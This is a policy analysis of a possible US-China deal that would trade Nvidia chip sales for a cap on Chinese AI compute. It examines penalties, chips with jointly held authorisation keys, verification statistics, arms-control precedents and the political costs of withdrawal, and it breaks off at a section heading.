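In the first year or two, a race would probably favour the United States, which has roughly ten times China's computing power. China would still be unable to buy Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese companies would need time to build the data centres that the limit had prevented. The US advantage would shrink if the deal had run for several years, because China would by then have a large stock of American chips that it could use without restriction.

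China could ask for the right to keep some sites ready, with power connections and empty buildings but no chips. Releasing China from the limit would then hurt the United States sooner. But these sites would also help China break the limit quickly, so the United States would have reason to refuse.

So far, this comparison covers only who gets ahead. If larger training runs raise the chance of a serious accident or a loss of control, both countries would be worse off after a release, and the leading side might create more of the danger. Iran's experience suggests another risk. After its release from the JCPOA, Iran built a larger uranium stockpile, and the dispute over that stockpile contributed to the bombing of its nuclear sites. The United States would be far less likely to attack China, but it could tighten chip controls beyond their pre-deal level.

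Restricting rare earth exports would be a stronger penalty, at least at first. These metals go into the powerful magnets used in cars, weapons and industrial motors, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. After Beijing began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, magnet shortages led Ford to idle a plant in Chicago. The return of H20 sales that summer, which Lutnick linked to magnet supplies, gives Beijing some evidence that this pressure can change American chip policy.

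China already uses this pressure without any agreement, so listing it as a penalty would add deterrence only if Beijing also promised not to restrict rare earths for other reasons while the deal was working. Washington might value such a promise because it would remove a threat to the current trade truce. But both sides would then have tied more of their economic relationship to the inspectors' findings, and a mistake about one data centre could stop car production in Michigan.

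The threat also weakens with use. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japanese buyers invested in an Australian supplier and found ways to use less. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine and plans a large new magnet plant, and guaranteed it a minimum price. If such projects succeed, the penalty would lose force over the same years that Chinese companies came to depend on American chips. The two governments would need to revise the list at each renewal.

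Other penalties look less dependable. China could stop buying soybeans, which would hurt farmers in states that presidents care about, but Washington can compensate them, as when Trump announced $12 billion in farm aid in December 2025 after a year of trade disputes. A cash deposit with a neutral bank would be more direct. In the model of China's choice, with a 10% annual risk of withdrawal, paying China 10 if the US withdrew without cause would cut China's net loss from 20 to 10 and raise the deal's value from 10 to 15. But it is hard to imagine Congress setting aside billions of dollars that might go to the Chinese government.

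### Chips that need permission to keep running

Export controls stop future deliveries, but a country that cheated would keep the chips it already had. Engineers could close that gap by making each chip require periodic authorisation. The chip would store a key for verifying authorisations and a counter that records how much the chip has been used. Each authorisation would allow a set amount of computation, after which the chip would stop or slow down until its owner entered another. The owner could do this by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

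James Petrie, who studies ways to govern AI hardware, proposed a version in 2024 that a chipmaker could install by updating a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. He estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had certain security features, and found public documents suggesting that Nvidia's H100 did. He also warned that someone with physical access could defeat it, although doing this reliably to thousands of chips might be expensive. China would have physical access to all of them, and more time and equipment than a smuggler.

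Authorisation would appeal to the United States because all 1 million chips would remain part of the threat even after the last delivery. Under the ten-tranche schedule, deterrence failed once fewer than 312,500 chips were left to deliver.

China would see the same feature as a reason not to buy. At a withdrawal risk of 10% a year, the deal's value to China would fall from 10 to zero if losing the delivered chips raised K, the one-off cost of a cut-off, from 20 to 40. The threat against cheating would grow from 30 to 40, but China would have no reason to sign the agreement.

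Beijing is already suspicious of American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals for location tracking and claims about remote shutdown technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. An agreement that required a shutdown function would openly add the kind of feature that Beijing had accused Nvidia of hiding.

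Joint control might answer part of this objection. The more promising arrangement gives one key each to the United States, China and a neutral body, and needs any two of them to authorise further use of the chips. China and the neutral body could then keep the chips running if the United States withdrew without cause, and the United States and the neutral body could stop them after a verified breach. If only the two governments held keys, Washington could stop the chips by refusing when both approvals were required, and Beijing could keep them running after it cheated when either approval was enough.

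In the model, this separates the two cases. Suppose 2 points of the 10% annual withdrawal risk come from false alarms, and only these and real breaches trigger the shutdown. The deal would then be worth 8 to China instead of zero, and the loss from being caught would rise to 48. China would gain slightly less than from ordinary chips, and the United States would have a much stronger threat.

The arrangement depends on the neutral body continuing to work. If its members resigned or could not agree, Washington could stop the chips by withholding its approval, because under periodic authorisation the chips run only if their authorisation is renewed. Reversing the rule, so that chips run until they receive a stop order, would let China block the order from reaching them. Longer authorisations, such as a year, would give Chinese companies more time to adapt but would also let a cheat use the chips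 for longer.

Nvidia would also remain a problem, because it is an American company that writes and approves the software on its chips. Washington could order it to release an update that ignored the shared keys. Joint control would therefore have to cover software updates too, with Chinese engineers free to examine the design. Nobody has built a system like this for two rival governments, and even with one in place, the engineers could not easily prove that the chip contained no other hidden switch.

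A less drastic version would require authorisation only for the fast connections that let thousands of chips train one model together. If authorisation lapsed, small groups of chips could still run existing models for hospitals, companies and other users, but China could not combine them for a very large training run. This would keep K closer to its original level and aim the penalty at the activity the agreement restricts. It would do less against a breach that involved secretly running models, and it would need hardware that Nvidia does not sell today.

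## Deciding whether China has cheated: evidence, triggers and proportion

The relief statute, the delivery schedule and the shared shutdown keys all treat China differently if it cheats, so someone has to decide whether it has. If the president decides, he can end the relief whenever he likes by declaring that China has cheated.

The United States can give up the power to withdraw at will and still keep the power to punish cheating, but only if something outside the president's control determines whether China cheated. That could be another decision-maker, such as an inspectorate, or a rule fixed in advance and tied to an event both governments can see. For example, chip deliveries might stop if inspectors are still locked out of a site after 72 hours. Fixed rules suit events like denied access and missed deadlines, but deciding whether a building outside Hangzhou contains 50,000 hidden chips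 requires someone to weigh evidence.

### How much does one alarm prove?

Suppose there is a 5% chance that China cheats in a given year. If it cheats, the United States and the inspectors have an 80% chance of raising an alarm. If it complies, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm, perhaps because a factory's power use looks suspicious or an informant lies. These numbers are invented.

In 1,000 such years, China would cheat in 50 and comply in 950. The years of cheating would produce 40 alarms and the years of compliance 47.5. The probability that China had cheated, given an alarm, would therefore be 40 / 87.5, or 46%. A government that ended the relief after every alarm would do so slightly more often when China was complying than when it was cheating.

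Now suppose the relief ends only if a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, also raises an alarm:

false alarms: 5% × 5% = 0.25% a year

detection: 80% × 80% = 64%

Over the 1,000 years, there would now be 32 correct double alarms and about 2.4 false ones, so the probability that China had cheated after a double alarm would be 93%.

In the model of China's choice, China can tolerate a 20% annual risk of withdrawal, and false alarms from a single check use up a quarter of that. If false alarms were the only risk, the deal would be worth 20 to China with one check and about 38.5 with two.

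Requiring a second check lowers the chance of detecting cheating from 80% to 64%, so the penalty must be heavier. To deter cheating worth 250,000 chips, the United States would have to threaten to withhold about 391,000 chips instead of 312,500. But the second check also gives China more to lose. If China loses the rest of the deal plus the one-off 20 when caught, its total loss is 40 with one check and 58.5 with two. Allowing for the chance of detection, the expected penalty rises from 32 to about 37. This advantage disappears if other causes of withdrawal are common. With a further 15% annual risk of withdrawal for political reasons, the expected penalty is 16 with one check and about 15 with two.

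An alarm's meaning also depends on what an official believed before it.

| Prior belief that China cheats this year | After one alarm | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99% |

Two honest officials who start from different beliefs could look at the same satellite picture, and one would see near-proof of cheating where the other saw a probable mistake. A second check brings their views closer together. Washington and Beijing will start from very different beliefs, which is a reason to set the standard of proof before anyone raises an alarm.

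This assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same informant, the second adds little. Suppose the second check repeats half of the false alarms that the first raises when China is complying. Double false alarms then rise to 2.5% a year, and the probability that China has cheated after a double alarm is only 57%.

The 80% figure is also optimistic for small hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner. If each check caught only 40% of violations, the two together would catch 16%, and the United States would have to threaten to withhold more than 1.5 million chips, about three years of deliveries.

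A better second check is a visit to the suspected site, because inspectors who know where to look miss much less. If they found 95% of real violations and wrongly accused 1% of innocent sites, the alarm and visit together would catch 76% of cheating and lead to a false accusation about once in 2,000 years. Inspectors would have to arrive before anyone could move the chips.

### Who should decide?

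Washington and Moscow mostly judged each other's compliance with their nuclear treaties. Each government analysed the data itself, and the treaties created no independent body to settle disputes (Podvig and Woolf 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty shows how an accusation of cheating can go wrong. The United States complained privately to Russia about a banned missile in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but the treaty's commission did not formally meet about it until late 2016. American officials named the missile only in late 2017 and described the alleged violation publicly a year later. They shared their evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia. Podvig and Woolf think the evidence was probably convincing. Even so, the two governments never agreed on the basic facts, and Russia answered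 with complaints about American drones and missile launchers.

A joint commission at least gives the governments a place to argue about facts. The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission because, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, both sides thought a permanent body would help them handle the problems that would inevitably arise. The hardest case concerned a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the United States spotted in the early 1980s and raised in the commission in 1983. The treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, since one in the interior might guide a nationwide missile defence.

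Soviet officials replied that the radar tracked objects in space, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own new radars in Greenland and Britain. After more than three years, Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that "extensive exchanges" in the commission and elsewhere had not corrected Soviet violations. Three members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 found that the radar's position broke the rule, although they largely agreed that it would be little use for missile defence. In September 1989, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle it. Under the illustrative deal, 3 million chips would reach China in six years.

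Joint commissions can also be too forgiving. START forbade Russia to put extra warheads on an existing type of missile, but in 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and called it a new type. The United States chose not to object, and the treaty's commission agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would distinguish the "new" missile from the old one. Podvig and Woolf note that this let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. Senators would worry that an administration that favoured chip sales might similarly overlook a hidden data centre.

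The International Atomic Energy Agency looks more like an independent judge, but governments decide whether a state has broken the rules. Under the agency's 1957 statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who reports it to a board of 35 governments. If the board agrees, it must tell the UN Security Council. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) shows that the process is much less automatic in practice. Member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The governors represent their countries' interests and usually prefer asking for more checks to accusing a fellow member.

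In 2003 the George W. Bush administration wanted Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, expecting this to send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want that yet. ElBaradei took legal advice and wrote of "breaches" instead. Iran then claimed that inspectors had never found non-compliance. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* calls this claim incorrect but partly blames the agency's confusing language for it.

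The board was also slow and selective. It took more than two years to reach a finding on Iran, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). In a later dispute over undeclared nuclear activities, the board passed its first critical resolution in June 2020 but did not find Iran in non-compliance until June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Nineteen governments voted for that finding and 11 abstained, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it (AAP, *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*). The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) lists six states that the agency has reported to the UN. South Korea and Egypt, both American partners, are not among them, although *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* treats their breaches as non-compliance in effect.

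The inspectors have a better record than the board. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded two weeks later, but the inspectors turned out to be right. They had resisted pressure from the United States, the agency's most powerful member, but it had no obligation to act on their finding.

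Arbitrators would be the most independent judges, but governments have been least willing to accept them on matters of security. In 2022, in cases brought by China and others, World Trade Organization panels ruled against the steel tariffs that Trump had justified on national security grounds. The Biden administration said it would not let the WTO decide such questions. China also refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration case over the South China Sea, and rejected the ruling in 2016. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, avoids this problem by letting governments settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so a government could prevent a verdict by declining to choose a judge.

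Arbitration between hostile governments has worked where money was available to enforce it. In 1981 the United States and Iran created a tribunal with three members from each country and three from elsewhere. It has settled nearly 4,000 claims and awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion. The money came from an account funded with frozen Iranian assets, so winners did not have to wait for Tehran to pay. A chip agreement has no close equivalent, because US export law would still apply to chips stored in another country, such as Singapore.

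Under a compute agreement, inspectors could establish the facts and an agreed list of breaches could determine the penalty, without a decision by a board of governments. A panel of three, with one member from each country and a neutral chair, would rule only on disputes about procedure or the meaning of the text. A finding would stand unless both governments rejected it, so neither could veto it alone, much as no single country could veto the return of UN sanctions under Resolution 2231. Members would serve until they were replaced. Otherwise a government could disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals body, which stopped functioning in December 2019.

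The finding would then need some force in American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, as binding US law. Congress could reduce this problem by allowing the Commerce Department to stop licences only after it receives the inspectors' report. There is a precedent in Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president restrict a surge of imports only after the US International Trade Commission has examined whether it is seriously injuring an American industry. The commission has up to six members, with no more than three from one party. Trump used Section 201 for tariffs on washing machines and solar panels in 2018, but for steel and Chinese goods he used other laws, which require no finding from the commission.

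### A for-cause rule, step by step

The model relief statute let BIS stop licences after publishing a finding that China had cheated. A fuller rule would spell out what counts as cheating, how Washington must complain, how long China has to respond, and what it would lose.

**Listed breaches.** The INF dispute was mainly about facts, but Podvig and Woolf note that the treaty also defined a cruise missile's range rather vaguely, which would have made detailed discussion difficult even if both governments had been ready for it. A list of breaches with numerical limits would make such discussions easier. The limits below are illustrative.

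| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The register is late, or wrong by fewer than 500 chips | China corrects it within 30 days and loses nothing |
| Inspectors find an undeclared site | The site closes, and the United States withholds two chips for each one hidden |
| China keeps inspectors out for more than 72 hours | Deliveries stop until they get in |
| Inspectors find more than 100,000 hidden chips, or a third hidden site within two years | The relief ends |

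A president looking for a pretext would seize on trivial errors, so China loses no chips for the errors in the first row. China would look for gaps. For example, its companies might rent computing power in Malaysia and argue that the ceiling covers only chips on Chinese soil. The two governments would have to settle such questions in the text and update the list at each renewal.

**Notice.** The complaint should name the site, the breach and what would put it right. Russia could say for years that it did not know what would satisfy the United States. When Washington has to protect its sources, it could give inspectors an address without explaining how it learned of the site. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments have agreed to open a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and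 they could send these notices through it. To discourage a president from filing repeated complaints, the agreement could make a government that loses three in a year wait six months before filing again, unless inspectors themselves find new evidence.

**Time to explain or cure.** The International Atomic Energy Agency has to give an accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure its governors, which invites delay. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A compute agreement could copy those deadlines and start the inspectors' 30-day investigation on the day of the complaint, without waiting for Beijing to reply.

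China should be able to correct a breach without admitting it. The Obama administration seems to have insisted that Russia admit violating the INF Treaty before the two sides discussed a remedy, and Russia refused. In 1988, by contrast, Moscow dealt with some American complaints under the same treaty without admitting fault, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. A chance to correct a breach also helps when a Chinese company has hidden chips from its own government. But a deliberate cheat could use a hidden site until someone found it, then close it to escape the penalty. Closing the site should therefore stop the penalty from growing but not cancel it, and inspectors should certify that the chips have gone to a declared site.

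The US could scale penalties to the breach by withholding two chips for each one China hides. If a hidden chip is worth as much to China as a delivered one, this deters cheating as long as the chance of detection is at least 50%. For a hidden site of 50,000 chips, the US would withhold one tranche of 100,000.

Scaling penalties to the breach also reduces the harm from false alarms. In the model, if there were a 5% annual chance of a false alarm and it ended the relief, the deal would be worth 20 to China. If a false alarm removed only one tranche, worth 2, the deal would be worth 39, about as much as with the second check. A deal with scaled penalties could therefore accept weaker proof for small breaches and require the second check only for a breach that would end the relief.

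China might decide that cheating is worth a modest penalty. A secret training run with an important military use might be worth far more than 100,000 chips, so large or repeated concealment should end the relief. Washington might also refuse a proportionate remedy. It rejected Soviet offers to freeze work on the Krasnoyarsk radar or convert it to another use, and insisted on demolition. Podvig and Woolf say this may have been too harsh, but think American firmness probably protected the ABM Treaty.

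**Emergency suspension.** Some evidence is too alarming to leave for 30 days. The president could suspend deliveries immediately, but the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless inspectors had confirmed a breach, and exporters would then ship what they had held back. At 500,000 chips a year, a 30-day suspension would delay about 41,000 chips. Scher and colleagues similarly let the head of their technical body tighten or loosen certain limits at once when delay would create a security risk, with the change lapsing after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. Since that council decides by consensus, one government could end a justified emergency change by refusing to vote, so inspectors would be better placed to confirm a suspension.

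A president could still suspend sales every month on fresh rumours, so after two unconfirmed suspensions in a year, a third should count as withdrawal without cause. China might try to outlast the 30 days by keeping inspectors away, but blocking inspectors is itself a listed breach. If inspectors got in but could not reach a conclusion, both sides' obligations would pause for up to 90 days under the reciprocal snapback.

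### The case for keeping relief freely revocable

Some advocates of export controls would reject this arrangement. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) opposed any H200 sales. It warned that Chinese forces were adding AI to autonomous weapons while Beijing pressured US allies, and that allowing the sales would set a bad precedent for later talks. Anyone who accepts that view would want any relief to be easy to end.

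They could point out that the threat of withdrawal gives the United States leverage. Stefanovich (2020) writes in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* that Moscow gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar largely to stop the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty and building a nationwide missile defence. New Paradigms Forum quotes an American warning that new agreements on strategic weapons and space would be impossible until Moscow corrected the violation. This pressure worked after the commission had failed for years to get the violation corrected.

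But Gorbachev could end the American threat by demolishing the radar. The treaty then lasted 13 more years, until Bush withdrew for reasons unrelated to Soviet or Russian compliance. If Moscow had expected Washington to leave soon anyway, it would have had less reason to give up the radar. Likewise, Beijing would have less reason to give up a hidden data centre if it expected Washington to leave a compute agreement soon anyway.

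The United States would mainly give up the ability to threaten to cut off chip sales to win concessions on other issues, such as tariffs, rare earths or fentanyl. Someone who values those concessions more than a limit on Chinese computing power should prefer revocable relief, and would have little interest in a compute agreement anyway.

The sovereignty objection is that no government will let outsiders decide a question of national security. The WTO and South China Sea cases support this, and Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it considers necessary for its own safety. But under a for-cause rule, Congress could still end the relief whenever it wanted. Inspectors would decide only whether the United States had left because China cheated, and so whether it owed the agreed penalty. Many senators would still dislike giving foreign inspectors that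 much influence.

A harder objection is that the rule protects a cheat nobody can prove guilty. If two checks must both catch a violation and each catches 80%, inspectors miss 36% of cheating in the first year. A hidden data centre that stays open would then have only a 13% chance of escaping notice for two years. But if each check catches only 40%, the site has a 42% chance of escaping notice for five years. American officials might be fairly sure it existed and still be unable to act. For someone who expects inspections to work that badly, revocable relief makes more sense than a for-cause rule, and refusing to sell the chips may make more sense than either.

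### A Taiwan crisis and other disputes about something else

Suppose China's coast guard starts turning back ships bound for Taiwan while every Chinese data centre stays within the compute limit. The emergency clause in the model statute does not apply because US and Chinese forces are not fighting. No president would keep approving chip sales. If the agreement gave him no lawful way to stop the sales, he would be tempted to accuse China of breaking the compute limit, and he would press the inspectors to agree.

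The agreement could instead let either government suspend it over a listed security crisis without accusing the other of cheating. Chip sales and the compute limit would pause on the same day, cameras would keep running in the declared data centres, and after six months the governments would either resume the deal or let it end. The United States would lose the limit just when China might most want to train military models. China would also lose some certainty. If such crises had a 2% chance of ending the deal each year, and nothing else could end it, its value to China would fall from 40 to 30.

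The list would be difficult to draft because Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would not sign a text that named it. Negotiators might refer instead to interference with civilian shipping outside a country's own waters, but China would understand that this meant Taiwan and would dispute whose waters they were. A blockade might make such a clause unnecessary anyway, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, including the H200, and few new ones could leave the island.

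Smaller disputes should stay off the list. If Chinese hackers broke into an American power company, the president could respond with sanctions, indictments or tariffs, and chip exports would continue. Many Americans would object, as they did when Hamas attacked Israel weeks after the Biden administration agreed to release Iranian money.

Misconduct by a chip buyer needs different treatment. If Tencent passed chips to a military laboratory, the United States would reasonably want to stop selling to Tencent. If the inspectors confirmed the transfer, BIS could revoke the company's licence and offer its share of the quota to other Chinese buyers. China would still receive 500,000 chips a year, so an administration could not reduce the total by revoking licences one company at a time.

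## What withdrawal would cost each side: reputation, lost sales and chip reserves

Rules about cheating will restrain a president only if he would lose something by ignoring them. If he ended chip sales while China was complying, he would free China from the compute limit, and he might also lose votes, other governments' trust and the support of American companies. China's loss would depend on how long its companies could manage without new American chips. Negotiators could try to increase Washington's losses from an American withdrawal and reduce Beijing's.

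A small extension of the model illustrates how much the president would have to lose by withdrawing for the deal to be worthwhile to China. Suppose that each year some dispute offers him a political gain from cutting off chips, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and that he withdraws when the gain exceeds his loss. If he would lose 8, he withdraws in 20% of years and the deal is worth nothing to China. If he would lose 9, the risk falls to 10% and the deal is worth 10. But raising his loss from 2 to 3 would cut the risk only from 80% to 70%, and China should refuse the deal either way. A modest loss of reputation therefore helps only when he already has other strong reasons not to withdraw.

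### Do voters punish a broken promise?

In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that leaders who back away from public commitments face what scholars now call audience costs. Political opponents can accuse them of damaging the country's honour, and voters may turn against them. Because foreign governments know this, they take public commitments more seriously. Fearon was writing about military threats, but other scholars soon applied the idea to international agreements.

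In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz tested part of the theory of audience costs by asking Americans to read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Respondents were about 16% more likely to disapprove of the president who had made the empty threat. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objects that this proves audience costs exist but doesn't compare them with the political cost of going to war. A president deciding whether to cut off chips would similarly weigh the votes he would lose by breaking his word against the votes he would win by being tough on China.

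Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that voters care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what he said. They also doubted that authoritarian governments understand audience costs as the theory assumes, which matters here because Beijing would have to rely on those costs.

Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, tried to separate voters' dislike of broken promises from their dislike of the policy itself. He recruited about 3,500 Americans online and told them that the president had restricted imports of metal brackets from Europe to save jobs at an American company. Approval was 68.8% among those who read no argument against the restriction and 58.0% among those who read that it violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue. An objection with no content lowered approval by about 4 points, so the broken agreement itself may account for only 6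 or 7 points of the 10.8-point drop.

The drop was 14 points among people with no opinion on trade. Among supporters and opponents of free trade it was 5 or 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. These groups were much smaller than the full sample, and even the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. But a second survey supports the pattern. When Chaudoin began by asking respondents questions that linked imports to lost jobs, the president lost only 2.4 points for breaking the agreement, instead of about 10.

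Most Americans probably have no firm view on H200 licences, like the people in Chaudoin's survey who reacted most to a broken promise. But someone would have to tell them that the president had broken one. In Fearon's account, the president's political opponents do this, though in December 2026 leaders of both parties want tighter chip controls. A president who ended chip sales might therefore get more praise than criticism from the other party. A compute limit could change this if some politicians came to value it, because they would then have a reason to attack him for losing it.

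Audience costs also fall mainly on the leader who made the promise. Trump had campaigned on leaving the JCPOA, as Carroll's Stimson Center commentary notes, so he was keeping a promise to his voters when he broke Obama's commitment to Iran. After the exit, 66% of Americans polled still favoured taking part in an agreement that exchanged some sanctions relief for nuclear limits, according to Good Authority's *Would Iranians welcome a new nuclear deal* (2019), but Trump did not return to the deal. Arias's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow* finds that a withdrawal announcement mainly influences the leader's own supporters, who then become less favourable to the agreement. The president who signed a chip deal would therefore risk more by ending it than a successor who had run against it.

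The agreement's design could give critics of withdrawal better arguments. In a third survey of about 500 people, Chaudoin varied whether the import restriction was said to break a promise, provoke European retaliation or violate international law. Each objection lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, though the effect of the broken promise alone was not quite statistically significant. The sample was too small to rank the objections, but the results suggest that a published list of Chinese penalties would give critics something concrete to warn voters about.

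Criticism from abroad may also help. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that when foreign countries shamed the United States over the Paris Agreement, Americans became more supportive of complying with it. But Americans would probably discount the same criticism from Beijing.

### What other governments learn from a broken promise

Some scholars doubt that governments judge each other by their records. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that leaders attribute a rival's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. He was studying resolve in the crises before the First World War. If Chinese officials judged promises the same way, they would see a cut-off as typical of the United States and attribute five years of steady shipments to Nvidia's lobbying. The survey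 by Cebul and colleagues is evidence against Mercer's view, since Americans gave China some credit for its restraint towards Vietnam.

Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders in a crisis look at the other side's power and interests rather than its past conduct. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet Western officials took his later threats no less seriously. On this view, Beijing would care less about the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal than about who in Washington would gain from keeping the compute agreement. The New Republic's *How to Torpedo U.S. Credibility* takes a similar position on threats, but argues that potential partners to an agreement consider whether joining is likely to work out well for them. By that standard, it called abandoning the Iran deal disastrous.

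Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* provides the broadest evidence. It covers ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and identifies 222 cases in which one country was the first to leave a treaty that still bound the others. In the seven years after a withdrawal, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing country than before. Outside countries showed no similar change, although they had seen the same withdrawal. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

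The data stop before Trump's withdrawals and cover only multilateral treaties. But if the pattern holds, leaving a two-country chip deal would damage relations mainly with China, with which the United States has little goodwill to lose. Schmidt's account of reactions to the JCPOA exit also suggests this. Australia, which was not a party, regretted the decision, but its prime minister added that Trump had promised to withdraw.

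Polls of Iranians suggest that the US exit from the nuclear deal may not have done most of the damage to Washington's reputation. Slavin reported that the share confident that the United States would keep its obligations fell from 45% in September 2015 to 19% in December 2016, a month after Trump's election. Good Authority gives 12% for 2018. The share who thought Iran's experience proved concessions were not worthwhile rose only from 67% in January 2018, before the exit, to 72% that December. By then most Iranians already thought that Washington had not lifted all the sanctions it had promised to lift, though many had expected more relief than the deal contained. Under a compute agreement, slow licensing followed by an election could similarly destroy Chinese confidence before anyone formally withdrew. University of Maryland pollsters also found a growing majority of Iranians who preferred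 economic self-sufficiency to more trade, and Beijing has responded to chip controls by pursuing self-sufficiency too.

The evidence from what governments did afterwards is mixed. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in Singapore five weeks after the exit, though the meeting committed him to little. Iran, in talks on restoring the JCPOA in 2021 and 2022, asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and the Biden administration replied that it could not bind a successor. Iran reportedly also wanted to keep its newer centrifuges in sealed storage instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly if the relief ended. The talks failed for several reasons, but Iran's demands are fairly direct evidence that a country will ask for more protection once the United States has broken a promise to it.

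### Summit pledges and promises shared with allies

Trump and Xi could announce the chip quota together at a summit. Washington tightened its chip controls in the same month that the two leaders reached their Shenzhen understanding on military AI, so a pledge on one subject may do little to restrain policy on another. A pledge of 500,000 chips a year until a named date would be easier to hold a president to, since anyone could compare the number with the shipments. But he would be staking only his own reputation, not his successor's.

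Including allies in the agreement might do more to discourage a US withdrawal. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, and US export controls depend partly on their cooperation. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that charging companies 15% of their China revenue for export approvals weakened the security argument that had persuaded those allies to accept large losses. If these countries were parties to the compute agreement, a US exit would break a promise to them too, and they might be slower to help with the next set of controls.

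Allies could not stop an exit, however. Britain, France and Germany were parties to the JCPOA, and the United States left anyway. The MATCH Act would also let Washington impose controls on foreign companies directly, which would reduce its need for allied governments' consent. And if China cheated, Washington would have to persuade several allied governments before all the chip controls could return.

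### American companies as defenders of the deal

Companies that would lose sales are the most obvious American opponents of withdrawal. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue. It forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter, with no data-centre revenue from China (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 500,000 H200s in the illustrative deal would bring in $12.5 billion a year, still less than 3% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate.

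But lobbying is cheap compared with such sales, since one year of the illustrative deal would earn about 2,500 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia spent nearly $5 million that year, up from $90,000 in 2022, and that its lobbyists increased from four to 34. The Semiconductor Industry Association, on whose board Nvidia's general counsel sits, spent another $1.8 million.

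The spending seems to have worked at first. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Congress dropped the act from that year's defence bill, and Trump approved H200 sales that December.

Nvidia's influence then collapsed within weeks. In November 2026 Huang resigned after admitting to affairs, including one with a woman suspected of spying for China. Her company was under investigation for export violations, though it denies wrongdoing. Huang returned as chief executive after 11 days, with Trump's help, but the scandal had revived support for the chip bills in both parties. On 3 December senators questioned him on television about Nvidia's compliance, and Eastland reports that he agreed that the most advanced chips should go to US companies. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress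 eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, predicting a bargain in which Trump got Huang back and Congress got more control over chips. When a company is nearly alone in defending a policy, as the satellite makers were in the 1990s, its loss of influence can end the policy.

Industry support could also make it harder to withdraw when China cheats, and a better reputation would not fix this. Nvidia would lose the same sales whether the president withdrew arbitrarily or because China had cheated. Sources told CBS News that Nvidia's general counsel sometimes called Lutnick and Kessler several times a day. If inspectors reported a hidden data centre, those officials could expect Nvidia to call and argue that the evidence was weak.

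Makers of chipmaking equipment have more at stake. The Dutch company ASML, the leading supplier of machines that print circuits on silicon, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Including such machines in the relief would give the agreement stronger defenders, but those sales would be much harder to undo than chip sales if China cheated. It might be safer to win more supporters through what China gives in return. If the agreement guaranteed supplies of rare-earth magnets, American carmakers would have a reason to defend it, and they would lose that reason if China broke the agreement and stopped the supplies.

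### How India lost its fuel, and what negotiators did about it

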